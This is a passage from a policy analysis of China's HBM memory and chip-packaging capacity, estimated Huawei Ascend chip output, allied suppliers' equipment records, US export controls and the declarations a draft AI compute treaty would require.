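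Packaging could become the limit later. At the end of 2027, CXMT could be making 1.7 million stacks a month, which would require about 17,000 packaging wafers a month. SemiAnalysis forecasts 100,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2028. If half of the product works, that output would require about 31,000 packaging wafers a month. SJ Semiconductor's planned additions would not cover that on their own, and JCET's new plant would only just be opening.

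Larger chips would put more pressure on packaging capacity. According to Epoch AI, Huawei wants to quadruple the performance of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in 2028, while transistor density will rise by only about 20 percent. Most of the gain therefore has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. If packages grow faster than the number of HBM stacks in them, each packaging wafer will use fewer stacks. Larger packages also fail more often, and each failure wastes more good silicon.

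Spare packaging capacity makes uncounted memory more dangerous to a treaty, because anyone who smuggles or hides a batch of HBM stacks can use existing lines to turn them into AI chips. If packaging becomes scarcer than HBM, extra stacks will have to wait for a free line, and inspectors could learn more from counting finished packages. A treaty that counted only stacks or only packages would depend on a forecast of whether memory or packaging will be scarcer, and that forecast could be wrong within two years.

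### Shared plants and a growing list

The same companies package AI chips and ordinary products, often at the same sites. SJ Semiconductor packages phone processors, radio chips, memory and fingerprint sensors, and is moving into car chips. *Chinese chip packaging giant JCET plans US$1.1b AI chip packaging plant* (Li, 2026) reports that JCET's Lingang plant will serve AI computing, high-density memory and car electronics. In March 2026, JCET opened another plant in the same district only for car chips.

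Inspectors can't treat every packaged chip as relevant, but they also can't ignore a plant just because most of its output is harmless. A company with suitable equipment could switch a line from phone chips to AI chips without changing the outside of the building. Foreign customers could also complicate inspections. AMD, for example, may object to inspectors seeing its designs at Tongfu, even if the US has signed the treaty.

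SJ Semiconductor's business model may help with record-keeping. It charges customers to process wafers they supply, so it should know whose silicon arrived and who received the finished packages. But its five largest customers account for more than 90 percent of its revenue, according to TrendForce's *SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Wins IPO Nod as China Bets on Advanced Packaging* (2026), so it has a strong reason to protect their secrets.

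The number of relevant companies is also growing. In 2024, a treaty partner could have covered most of China's 2.5D packaging, measured by revenue, by watching SJ Semiconductor. By September 2026, twenty firms were moving into advanced packaging, including specialists and start-ups, according to *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* (Li, 2026). Many may never join a processor to HBM, but a list of sites drawn up when a treaty begins would need regular updates. Forehope also plans a 2.1-billion-yuan packaging plant in Malaysia. Its announced products are not AI chips, but a declaration limited to Chinese territory would omit that plant and any that Chinese firms later build abroad.

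## How many AI chips could an all-Chinese supply chain produce?

By the end of 2026, CXMT could be starting production each month of enough HBM for about 92,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, which together have the computing power of roughly 46,000 H100s. Total output for 2026 will be much lower than a full year at that rate. The most detailed public model implies that Chinese HBM will go into about 310,000 of these chips in 2026, which is probably an overestimate. By 2028, chips with Chinese HBM could add about 1.5 million H100-equivalents a year. These figures exclude the roughly 750,000 Huawei chips a year that use a slower kind of memory.

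### From wafers to chips

The calculation follows the memory from the wafer to the finished package:

chips = *W* × *n* × *y*₁ ÷ *h* × *y*₂ ÷ *s* × *y*₃

A plant starts *W* wafers for HBM, each holding *n* dies, and a share *y*₁ of those dies are good. Each stack takes *h* good dies, so dividing the number of good dies by *h* gives the number of stacks, of which a share *y*₂ work. Each AI chip needs *s* working stacks, so dividing the number of working stacks by *s* gives the number of chips that can be packaged, of which a share *y*₃ work.

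The 950DT has four memory stacks, according to Huawei documentation cited by Epoch AI. Huawei lists a version with 144 gigabytes of memory and one with 96, both with the same memory speed. A 144-gigabyte chip with one dead stack would have 108 gigabytes and lose a quarter of its memory speed, so Epoch AI concludes that the smaller version has four working stacks of eight dies each instead of twelve. CXMT is also more likely to be able to mass-produce eight-die stacks than twelve-die ones.

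Wang and colleagues supply the wafer starts and the two memory yields. The number of dies per wafer is a round figure that fits a die of about 125 square millimetres. The packaging yield of 80 percent is the one Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's earlier chips. For one month at the end of 2026, the calculation is:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 30,000 wafers × 500 dies | 15 million dies |
| × 0.35 die yield | 5.25 million good dies |
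| ÷ 8 dies per stack | 656,000 stacks |
| × 0.70 stacking yield | 459,000 working stacks |
| ÷ 4 stacks per chip | 115,000 sets of four |
| × 0.80 packaging yield | 92,000 chips |

Only about a fifth of the dies on the original wafers end up in a working chip. In a 2025 keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's Eric Xu said the 950 series performs one quadrillion operations per second in an 8-bit format. An H100 performs 1.979 quadrillion, so 92,000 of the Huawei chips have the combined speed of about 46,000 H100s.

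If four of the inputs are each 20 percent too high, the answer is about twice what it should be.

### Why the year-end rate overstates the year

Multiplying the December rate by twelve gives 1.1 million 950DTs for 2026, about four times too many.

Part of the error comes from ignoring growth during the year. If CXMT's HBM wafer starts rose steadily through 2026, they averaged 17,500 a month, or 210,000 for the year rather than 360,000.

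The five-month lag accounts for the rest. Chips completed in 2026 contain memory from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026, when CXMT's HBM lines were much smaller. If wafer starts rose steadily, CXMT would have started about 86,000 wafers from January to July 2026. The last five months of 2025 add at most 25,000. The total is between a quarter and a third of 360,000, in line with Epoch AI's figure of 90,000.

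Because of the lag, many chips are still in production when a year ends. On the same assumptions, CXMT will start about 124,000 HBM wafers between August and December 2026. These will provide enough memory for about 380,000 950DTs, more than the total produced in 2026, but all of them will be finished in 2027. As percentage growth slows, the year-end rate moves closer to the year's average, so multiplying the December rate by twelve would overstate output by a factor of only about 1.7 in 2027 and 2028.

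### Huawei's output in 2026

Most of the chips that Huawei makes in 2026 contain no Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's median estimate of the total is 1.5 million Ascend chips, with combined computing power equal to that of 880,000 H100s. The table divides them by type of memory. The last column is calculated from Epoch AI's total and its method of comparing chips.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
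|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Newly smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI counts the older 910C as a larger fraction of an H100 than a 950. The 910C can't calculate in the 8-bit format used to compare the 950 with an H100, so Epoch AI compares it in a 16-bit format, where the H100's lead is smaller.

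The formula gives almost the same result for the third row. Huawei can make about 234,000 950DTs if it receives 75 percent of the memory from CXMT's 90,000 wafers and all the output of XMC, which Epoch AI assumes is a tenth the size of CXMT. This checks the arithmetic but is little evidence that the inputs are right, since they come largely from the same sources.

The foreign HBM comes mainly from Samsung. SemiAnalysis reports that Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks China had stockpiled. Samsung shipped seven million of them in the month after the United States announced export controls in December 2024, before the controls took full effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the stockpile. It then subtracts the memory in the 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs that Huawei made from late 2024 through 2025, allowing for packaging losses. The remainder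 would have been enough for 280,000 910Cs in 2026. Memory smuggled in during 2025 let Huawei use less of the stockpile, which raises the figure to 430,000.

The smuggling estimates are much weaker, and Epoch AI calls its own figure a scenario rather than a point estimate. It bases the figure on the published monthly revenues of CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors that allegedly helped HBM reach China. It assumes that revenue above their normal level was payment for smuggled HBM at $15 per gigabyte. The HBM for 80,000 950DTs would add only about $180 million, so a few large legitimate orders could distort the result. SemiAnalysis believed in September 2025 that this route had closed. Wang and colleagues have since described others, including re-export through offices in third countries and shipments of partly assembled modules from which Chinese companies recover the memory.

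The total of 1.5 million is better supported. It matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship, and a broker's note summarised in 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) also gives a target of about 750,000 for the 950PR.

Many of the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM will probably not appear until 2027. At the end of November, the same note forecast volume supply only for the end of 2026 or early 2027, because of limited production capacity, not weak demand. The first computing cluster to use 950DTs did begin operating in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). But the project cost about $150 million, so even if the whole budget went on chips at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI considers reasonable, the cluster would have only 7,500.

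Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. If it does, Huawei will lose the memory supply for chips with the computing power of 340,000 H100s a year. At its end-2026 production rate, CXMT would need more than seven months to make enough HBM to replace that supply, even if it sold all its HBM to Huawei. Huawei's total chip output could therefore fall in 2027 even as it makes more chips with Chinese HBM, which no foreign supplier can count.

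### From Huawei to all of China

Epoch AI's estimates cover only Huawei, but a treaty would limit all of China. Other chip designers also want CXMT's HBM, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of it will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028. With XMC's output included, Huawei would receive about 77 percent of China's HBM stacks in 2026 and 68 percent in 2028.

The estimates for Huawei therefore need to rise by about 29 percent for 2026 and 47 percent for 2028. China's HBM would support the equivalent of 310,000 950DTs in 2026, or about 157,000 H100-equivalents.

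This correction assumes that Cambricon, Alibaba and the others get as much computing power from each gigabyte of memory as Huawei does, and lose as many packages. A designer that put less memory beside each processor would get more computing power from the same stacks. The correction also assumes that memory goes into chips in the year it is made, which is doubtful for 2026. CXMT sent engineering samples to Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head only in October, according to EconoTimes, so neither is likely to have sold many chips with CXMT's memory by December. Cambricon is short of parts, and its latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). Any stacks that CXMT made for such customers in 2026 may still be in storage and could go into chips later.

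The figure for the foreign stockpile needs a similar correction. If Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, other Chinese buyers received 2.6 million. After packaging losses, that is enough for about 260,000 chips with as much memory as a 910C. Epoch AI's model covers only Huawei's share, so it doesn't estimate how many of the other buyers' stacks remain.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of China's domestic AI computing power, counting chips with any kind of memory. China's total for 2026 would then be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

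### The chip that an HBM count would miss

The 950PR and the 950DT have the same processor dies and peak speed but different memory. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes that can deliver 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 terabytes a second for the 950DT.

Huawei designed the 950PR and the 950DT for different work. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill, and then writes its answer piece by piece, a stage called decode. Prefill involves a lot of arithmetic for each byte the chip reads from memory, so slow memory delays it less than it delays decode, in which the chip has to read much of the model again for every piece of text. Xu presented the 950PR as a chip for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT as one for decode and training.

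Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones. A purported photograph shows memory modules too far from the processor dies to be HBM. Also, when the 950PR went into mass production in early 2026, CXMT was making plenty of LPDDR but very little HBM. But Huawei calls the memory HiBL 1.0 and describes it as a low-cost HBM, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it could be a custom design between the two. If a treaty used the term "HBM" without defining it, parties could dispute whether it covered the memory in half of Huawei's chips.

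If Epoch AI is right, a rule that counted only HBM would miss most of the computing power China can build with its own memory. The 950PR and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM together come to 990,000 chips in 2026, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents, three-quarters of which are in the 950PR.

These chips would be less useful for some of the work that a treaty would restrict. SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that slower memory was unsuitable for leading language models that use modern reinforcement learning, or for running models at large scale. But a limit set in H100-equivalents depends on arithmetic speed, so a 950PR counts as much as a 950DT. Counting processor dies would include both. Huawei has scheduled a 960PR for the third quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), so this second line of chips looks likely to continue.

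### How the answer moves

The next table starts from the monthly rate of 92,000 chips and changes one thing at a time.

| Case | Chips a month | H100-equivalents a month |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 92,000 | 46,000 |
| 20 percent of dies reach working stacks | 75,000 | 38,000 |
| 40 percent of dies reach working stacks | 150,000 | 76,000 |
| 60 percent of dies reach working stacks | 225,000 | 114,000 |
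| 5,000 HBM wafers a month | 15,000 | 8,000 |
| 60,000 HBM wafers a month | 184,000 | 93,000 |
| 175,000 HBM wafers a month | 536,000 | 271,000 |
| 950DT with twelve-die stacks | 51,000 | 26,000 |
| Ascend 960DT instead of 950DT | 31,000 | 31,000 |

A fast increase in output would most likely come from better yield. The base case assumes a yield of about 25 percent, within current estimates of 20 to 40 percent. If CXMT reached 60 percent, the middle of the range that the Chinese industry expects for the second quarter of 2027, it would produce nearly two and a half times as many chips from the same number of wafers.

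Wafer allocation has the widest range because it is partly a political choice. The figure of 175,000 is half of the total DRAM capacity that Wang and colleagues forecast for CXMT at the end of 2026. The DRAM plants would already exist, but switching that much capacity to HBM would have to wait for more HBM tools. The packages would also need about 27,000 packaging wafers a month, more than SJ Semiconductor plans to add in total.

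Memory is the scarce part, so total computing power depends partly on how much of it each chip uses. The 144-gigabyte version of the 950DT has the same computing power as the 96-gigabyte version but uses 50% more memory dies, and its taller stacks fail more often. Huawei's next chip, the 960DT, has 288 gigabytes, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). It is twice as fast as the 96-gigabyte 950DT but needs three times the memory, so a given supply of HBM produces a third less computing power. Huawei originally planned the 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027, but AsiaOne reports that the 960DT will now arrive in the first quarter of that year. The earlier launch could therefore reduce the total computing power that Huawei can build in 2027.

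The way Huawei stacks its memory could change the formula. 中财网 describes Huawei's own HBM as five layers joined by bonding whole wafers together. Manufacturers usually test the dies first and stack only the good ones, but when whole wafers are bonded, a bad die in any layer can spoil the stack. At a die yield of 35 percent, about half a percent of stacks (0.35⁵) would contain five good dies. At 90 percent, 59 percent would. Manufacturers can repair some faults with spare circuits, so the real losses would be smaller, but the method makes sense only if die yields are far higher than in the base case. The description does not fit Epoch AI's reading of four eight-die stacks, and a teardown would be needed to resolve the discrepancy.

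### Whether SMIC can make enough processors

Processor dies are unlikely to limit production in the next two years. Huawei obtained about 2.9 million of them from TSMC. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, that is enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Those dies cannot be used in the 950, which depends much more on SMIC.

Huawei seems to have designed the 950 around SMIC's weaknesses. It uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C used two of about 665. Epoch AI's example of a phone processor with a 70 percent yield implies a yield of about 35 percent for the 950's die and 18 percent for the 910C's. Since more of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer, SMIC would get about 50 good dies per wafer instead of 14.

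After packaging losses, 50 good dies are enough for about 20 chips. At that rate, the 1.07 million 950PRs and 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would need about 4,400 SMIC wafers a month. SemiAnalysis forecast SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, so Huawei would need only about 7 percent of the 2026 capacity. SemiAnalysis also estimated that Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if HBM had not limited production.

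SMIC's capacity would matter more in the extreme case of 175,000 HBM wafers a month. Making the processors to go with that much memory would take about 27,000 SMIC wafers a month, nearly half of its advanced capacity in 2026, and SMIC also has to make phone processors and chips for other AI designers. Huawei's own chip factories could make some of the processors, but their output is even harder to estimate than SMIC's.

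### 2027, 2028 and 2030

Assuming the same five-month lag, SemiAnalysis's forecast for CXMT implies that memory from about 385,000 wafers would reach finished chips in 2027. If yields did not improve, CXMT and XMC together could supply enough memory for about 650,000 H100-equivalents if it all went into 96-gigabyte 950DTs, or about 440,000 if it all went into 960DTs. At a memory yield of 50 percent, both figures would roughly double.

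Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. The estimate is highly uncertain, but even at the extremes of its confidence intervals, Nvidia would produce more than 20 times as much. The gap is smaller for work that depends on memory bandwidth. Measured by bandwidth instead of arithmetic, Huawei's 2028 output would equal about 2.8 million H100s, or 3.2 percent of Nvidia's.

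By the formula, the 2028 estimate requires about 44 percent of CXMT's dies to end up in working stacks, assuming every chip is an Ascend 960 with 288 gigabytes of memory and the packaging yield stays at 80 percent. That share is well above the 2026 base case but below what the Chinese industry hopes to reach in 2027. Extending the estimate from Huawei to all of China gives about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The total would be about 0.8 million if that share stayed at 25 percent, and about 2 million if it reached 60 percent.

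Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's 2028 output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese makers. But Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible, and the memory would cost over $40 billion even at a low price.

In a much rougher scenario from Epoch AI, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 if China reached 600,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of that year. This is a single optimistic scenario, so output could easily be lower.

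Much of the increase comes from Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei will make only the Ascend 980, a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published. Epoch AI assumes it will have 384 gigabytes of memory and four times the computing power of the 960, which would give it three times as much computing power per gigabyte as the 960. At the 960's ratio, the same supply of memory would support only 4 to 6 million H100-equivalents.

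Chips with more computing power per gigabyte of memory also need more processor silicon, and Epoch AI warns that this could make SMIC the bottleneck. At the yields used above, and with transistors packed 20 percent more densely, 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents would take roughly 80,000 to 125,000 SMIC wafers a month. SMIC's advanced capacity is forecast to be 80,000 wafers a month in 2027. To reach Epoch AI's 2030 figures, China would therefore need much better processor yields or many more advanced wafers, in addition to enough memory.

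## What could allied suppliers still see?

Chinese memory and packaging plants still use machines, spare parts and materials from Japan, Europe, South Korea and the United States. The suppliers know what they sold and usually where they installed it, so their records can help a treaty partner estimate the most a plant could make, but not how much it actually makes. Chinese toolmakers are also replacing these suppliers for some production steps, and no allied company counts the Chinese machines.

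### The machines at each step

Epoch AI listed the main tools and suppliers for LogicFolding, Huawei's plan to stack processor dies, to judge whether Huawei could carry it out. Making HBM involves most of the same steps.

The first machines on the list etch and fill vias, the vertical holes in the DRAM wafers. Applied Materials' *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* describes a plating system that fills vias less than 3 microns wide and more than ten times as deep, without leaving gaps in the metal. The plant then glues the wafer to a rigid carrier so that the wafer survives being ground to a thickness of about 50 microns, and later cuts it into dies.

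The next step is joining the dies, and the method depends on the product. Epoch AI's list covers hybrid bonding, which CXMT probably doesn't need yet. DIGITIMES's *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap* reports that CXMT planned to make HBM3 by SK Hynix's method, which melts the solder between the layers and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. Hanmi, a South Korean company whose bonders press dies together with heat, is an important supplier for soldered stacks. According to a report cited by TrendForce, a halt in Hanmi's sales to China would sharply slow the expansion of HBM capacity there, and yield problems could raise wafer costs by nearly 30 percent. Hanmi is not on Epoch AI's list, so a government that tracked only the listed companies could miss the bonders that matter most for CXMT.

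The table combines Epoch AI's list with Chinese companies that offer tools for the same steps, whether or not any plant uses them in volume.

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | US export control | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching vias | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam yes, Tokyo Electron no | Naura, AMEC |
| Filling vias | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes | ACM Research, Naura |
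| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | Limited | Hwatsing, U-Precision, JSG |
| Temporary bonding | EV Group, SUSS MicroTec, 3M, Brewer Science, DISCO | No | Kingsemi |
| Cutting dies | DISCO, Panasonic, KLA | No | U-Precision |
| Hybrid bonding | EV Group, Besi, Applied Materials | No | Naura, Maxwell, Piotech |
| Inspection | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No | AMEC |

### What the United States controls

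The main American controls on HBM and the tools for making it date from December 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. Exporters need a licence to send China any HBM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, and officials normally refuse licences for Chinese buyers. All HBM in production at the time exceeded that threshold.

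The threshold applies whatever the manufacturer calls the memory. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, probably from four stacks. If each stack covers about 125 square millimetres, the memory delivers about 8 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, four times the threshold. The slower memory in the 950PR, which may or may not be a kind of HBM, would fall outside the definition only if its modules covered at least 800 square millimetres in total.

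The controls on stacking tools are narrower. They cover via etchers that cut more than 7 microns a minute, keep the depth even to within 2 percent and make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. They also cover certain etchers that expose the ends of the vias after grinding. But the rule exempts many machines shipped from allied countries. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes these exemptions as a reward for countries, such as Japan and the Netherlands, that adopt similar controls. The exemptions probably explain why Epoch AI lists Lam's via etchers as controlled but not Tokyo Electron's.

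Epoch AI also lists via-filling machines as controlled. The rule's entries for deposition machines mostly cover other metals, such as cobalt and tungsten, and none specifically covers plating vias with copper, so the restriction on some of these machines may depend on the buyer. Grinders and bonders are not on the rule's stricter lists, though some die bonders and tools for thin wafers are in a lightly controlled category.

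The latest American rule leaves these gaps open because it covers chips and their designers, not packaging machines. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that since 16 November, exporters have needed licences to send advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule also narrows an exemption that let foundries ship a chip without a licence if an approved packaging company confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) explains that designers based in those five countries or in China, or owned by companies there, can no longer use this exemption.

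The MATCH Act, a larger change still before Congress, would extend American controls on chipmaking equipment to European companies. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes a July move to add it to the annual defence bill. But Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that five EU countries, including Germany and France, backed the Dutch government's opposition to the bill at the end of November.

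IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) says the bill would bar ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, from servicing machines in China as well as selling them there. A ban on servicing would make it harder for Chinese plants to keep their machines running. It would also end the visits through which ASML learns where its machines are and whether they still work.

### What sales and service records can show

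If all the machines for one step come from known suppliers, the suppliers' sales records can be used to calculate an upper limit on production. For bonding, the most dies a plant can stack in a month is the number of bonders multiplied by the dies each places per hour and the hours in the month.

A bonder that placed 1,000 dies an hour without stopping would place 720,000 in a 30-day month. At the end of 2026, CXMT will have roughly 5.25 million good HBM dies to stack each month, enough to keep just over seven of these bonders busy. If the suppliers' records showed that CXMT had 20, it could stack up to 14.4 million dies a month, nearly three times as many. This limit doesn't depend on the front-end yield, one of the most uncertain numbers in any estimate of Chinese HBM, because only dies that have passed their tests are stacked.

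Purchases can also help check other estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reports that XMC bought equipment to process about 3,000 wafers a month, which is consistent with Epoch AI's assumption about XMC's output. But the article also says that XMC needs DRAM dies from another company, possibly CXMT. If CXMT supplies them, adding the two companies' output could count some dies twice, and XMC's equipment purchases would not show this.

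Suppliers usually know where a machine is because they install and repair it. A service call can confirm that a production line still exists and has not moved. Orders for materials are a rough sign of activity, since a plant uses up adhesive and grinding wheels as it processes wafers. A jump in orders could mean that the plant is busier or that it is stockpiling.

Buyers can hide some of this. The Republic of Agora (2024) describes Chinese companies using foreign shell companies to buy controlled products, and domestic traders redirecting technology through companies exempt from the controls. The supplier's invoice may then show the wrong owner and even the wrong city.

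A complete list of machines and their locations still leaves out most of what a treaty partner needs. It doesn't show how many hours the machines ran, how many of the stacks worked, or who received the finished chips. It may not show what the plant made, because the same grinder can thin wafers for HBM or for other products. These gaps are large compared with the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. If Chinese plants ran the same machines longer and made 10 percent more HBM chips than they declared, the extra chips would add up to about 4,600 H100-equivalents a month at the production rate estimated for the end of 2026.

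### Why Besi's sales are hard to interpret

Besi is the leading maker of machines that attach single dies by hybrid bonding, and it reports its Chinese revenue every quarter. Epoch AI found that China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter.

When China's share of Besi's equipment sales rose from 27 to 45 percent, the company went from selling 37 cents' worth of equipment there for every dollar it sold elsewhere to selling 82 cents' worth. The same rise would result if its Chinese sales had grown to 2.2 times their earlier level while its other sales stayed the same, or if its other sales had fallen 55 percent while its Chinese sales stayed the same.

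Other figures suggest that demand really was growing. Besi's fourth-quarter orders reached a record €250 million, more than twice the level a year earlier, and in early 2026 the number of hybrid bonders on order more than doubled again. But these figures are worldwide, and Epoch AI itself calls the evidence noisy.

Even if Chinese companies bought many more machines, the sales figures don't show why. Huawei's partners may have been preparing to stack phone processors, since the first LogicFolding chip was due in 2026. Memory makers may have been experimenting with future HBM, or packaging companies may have bought Besi's more conventional machines for other products. Some buyers may have been stockpiling in case of new controls, as Chinese companies did with Samsung's HBM in late 2024. If CXMT solders its stacks, as it planned to, it could increase its HBM output several times over without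 buying any hybrid bonders.

Besi's order book lists customers and models, so it would settle some of these questions, but a treaty partner would have to get that information from the company or the Dutch government. EV Group, the main supplier of machines that bond whole wafers, is private and publishes no accounts, so there is no public figure to start from. That gap is serious if Huawei makes its own HBM by bonding whole wafers, as a Chinese broker's note suggests.

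### How fast the view is fading

Machines that foreign companies have already delivered can run for years, and their sales will stay on record. But once a plant adds Chinese machines, those records no longer set an upper limit on its capacity and at best show its likely minimum.

Some Chinese tools are already in volume use. TrendForce cites a report that SK Hynix and Micron use ACM Research's cleaning machines on their HBM production lines. Orders for ACM's copper via-filling machine began to rise in the second half of 2024, and Samsung is among the customers. Naura has about 30 percent of the Chinese market for etching tools, according to Tom's Hardware. But it was unclear in January 2026 whether CXMT or anyone else had approved Naura's HBM tools for mass production.

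For other tools, the evidence is mostly company announcements and product lists. Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and Maxwell says its own is suitable for HBM. TrendForce lists grinding, polishing and cutting tools from U-Precision, but Tom's Hardware could not establish whether the company supplies HBM tools commercially. According to TrendForce (2025), AMEC told investors in June 2025 that its HBM and packaging products covered etching, deposition and inspection. Hwatsing is better established. Epoch AI describes it as China's emerging champion in polishing, and TrendForce cites a report that ranks it among the main Chinese suppliers of thinning machines. None of this evidence shows how many Chinese machines are running at CXMT or SJ Semiconductor.

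The foreign share will probably fall fastest in etching, filling and thinning. Tom's Hardware expects that if the new tools work, China could make HBM entirely with its own equipment within several years, though switching to untested machines could slow the improvement in yields. Poor inspection tools would slow it further, but a plant can still use them if it is willing to scrap more of its output, so sales of foreign inspection machines don't firmly limit production.

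Counting tools would be especially useful, because tools limit how quickly a DRAM maker can switch to HBM. But American controls may speed up the loss of visibility. When Lam cannot sell an etcher to a Chinese plant, the plant can buy one from Tokyo Electron or from a Chinese toolmaker such as Naura or AMEC. An allied government could still check Tokyo Electron's sales, but not those of the Chinese firms.

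Foreign parts inside Chinese machines are another, weaker source of information. The 2024 rule requires licences for many items that would help China build certain chipmaking tools. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) called for stronger controls on chipmaking equipment, speaking at a congressional hearing that also covered the equipment's components. Component sales might indicate how many machines a Chinese toolmaker could build, but not which plants received them.

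China will probably depend on foreign suppliers longest for lithography machines. Epoch AI doesn't expect it to produce advanced ones until after 2030. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* argues that CXMT can manage for now with older machines but will struggle to make HBM4E and later generations without the most advanced ones. However, CXMT uses its lithography machines for all its DRAM, and HBM takes up only about 9 percent of its wafers, so it could double that share without buying any new lithography machines.

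### Checking a declaration against the records

Supplier records would be most useful when China first declares its plants and equipment. Suppose it declared 15 Hanmi bonders at two sites, but Hanmi's records showed that the company had delivered 20 and made service calls at three sites. Treaty partners could ask what happened to the other five machines and what the third site makes. The answer might be innocent, such as a resale or a machine stripped for parts, but China would have to give one that others could check.

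A match between the records and the declaration would prove much less, because China could declare every foreign machine correctly and still leave out a production line equipped entirely by Chinese companies. Treaty partners would also need the plant's production records to know what the declared machines had made.

Allied governments would also have to collect the records before using them. They see licence applications for controlled tools, but most information about uncontrolled tools is in the files of toolmakers such as Hanmi, DISCO, Besi and EV Group. A treaty partner that wants this information should ask for delivery records from the past several years, back to when Chinese plants had fewer domestic alternatives. Those records would remain available if China left the treaty, but they would only cover what it had bought and would miss anything it had built since.

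## What would China have to declare?

China would have to declare every plant that makes or packages memory for AI chips, the memory and chips it already holds, and what each plant takes in and sends out every month. The most detailed draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, only outlines these declarations and leaves the details to annexes that do not yet exist. The treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons provide models for most of those annexes. They help least with declaring existing stocks, because no outsider watched China build them up.

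### What Article VI requires

Article VI of the draft covers chip production. An international office, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate tracking of every new AI chip until its owner installs it in a declared facility. Monitoring starts at fabrication, and the article names five activities: making HBM, making processors, testing, packaging and assembly. The list covers CXMT's HBM lines and SJ Semiconductor's packaging lines, although neither company designs AI chips.

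Where monitoring is impossible or has not begun, AI chip production must stop until the Technical Body accepts the arrangements. Countries get 120 days to register their existing chips, but Article VI sets no such period for plants, so China would have good reason to declare its known plants early. The halt would not affect a plant that China hides. It is also unclear whether the halt would apply to a memory plant, because it covers only the production of AI chips, and an HBM stack is not yet part of one.

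The article presumes approval for chip sales within and between member countries, but it requires both the United States and China to agree to every transfer of chipmaking equipment, even when buyer and seller are in the same country. Read literally, this clause would bar the Chinese toolmaker Naura from selling CXMT an etcher without American consent. China might well reject it, but the clause would document Chinese machines in Chinese plants, which are the largest gap in allied suppliers' records.

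The United States and China would also each have a veto over the Technical Body's decisions. The draft does not say who decides whether a plant is relevant. If the Technical Body decides, China could block the listing of a Chinese plant, and the United States could keep a listed plant closed by refusing to accept the monitoring there. The two countries would therefore do better to agree on a list of plants before the treaty takes effect.

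### What the draft leaves open

Scher and colleagues mark the missing pieces of their draft in square brackets. The annexes would have to define AI chips more precisely, specify which plants and "relevant hardware" count, list the equipment and set out the monitoring methods. The draft does not define HBM.

Loose memory could also go undeclared. Article V requires a register of the AI chips in every cluster above the limit, with their locations and serial numbers, and Article VI tracks newly made chips. Neither explicitly requires a country to declare HBM stacks it already has in storage.

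An earlier proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), has a similar limit. Its Global Compute Supply Registry would collect production volumes, specifications and sales records from makers of high-performance AI chips, but it would not show how many memory stacks a country had left over. A separate mechanism would track important components and tools.

### What chemical and nuclear declarations contain

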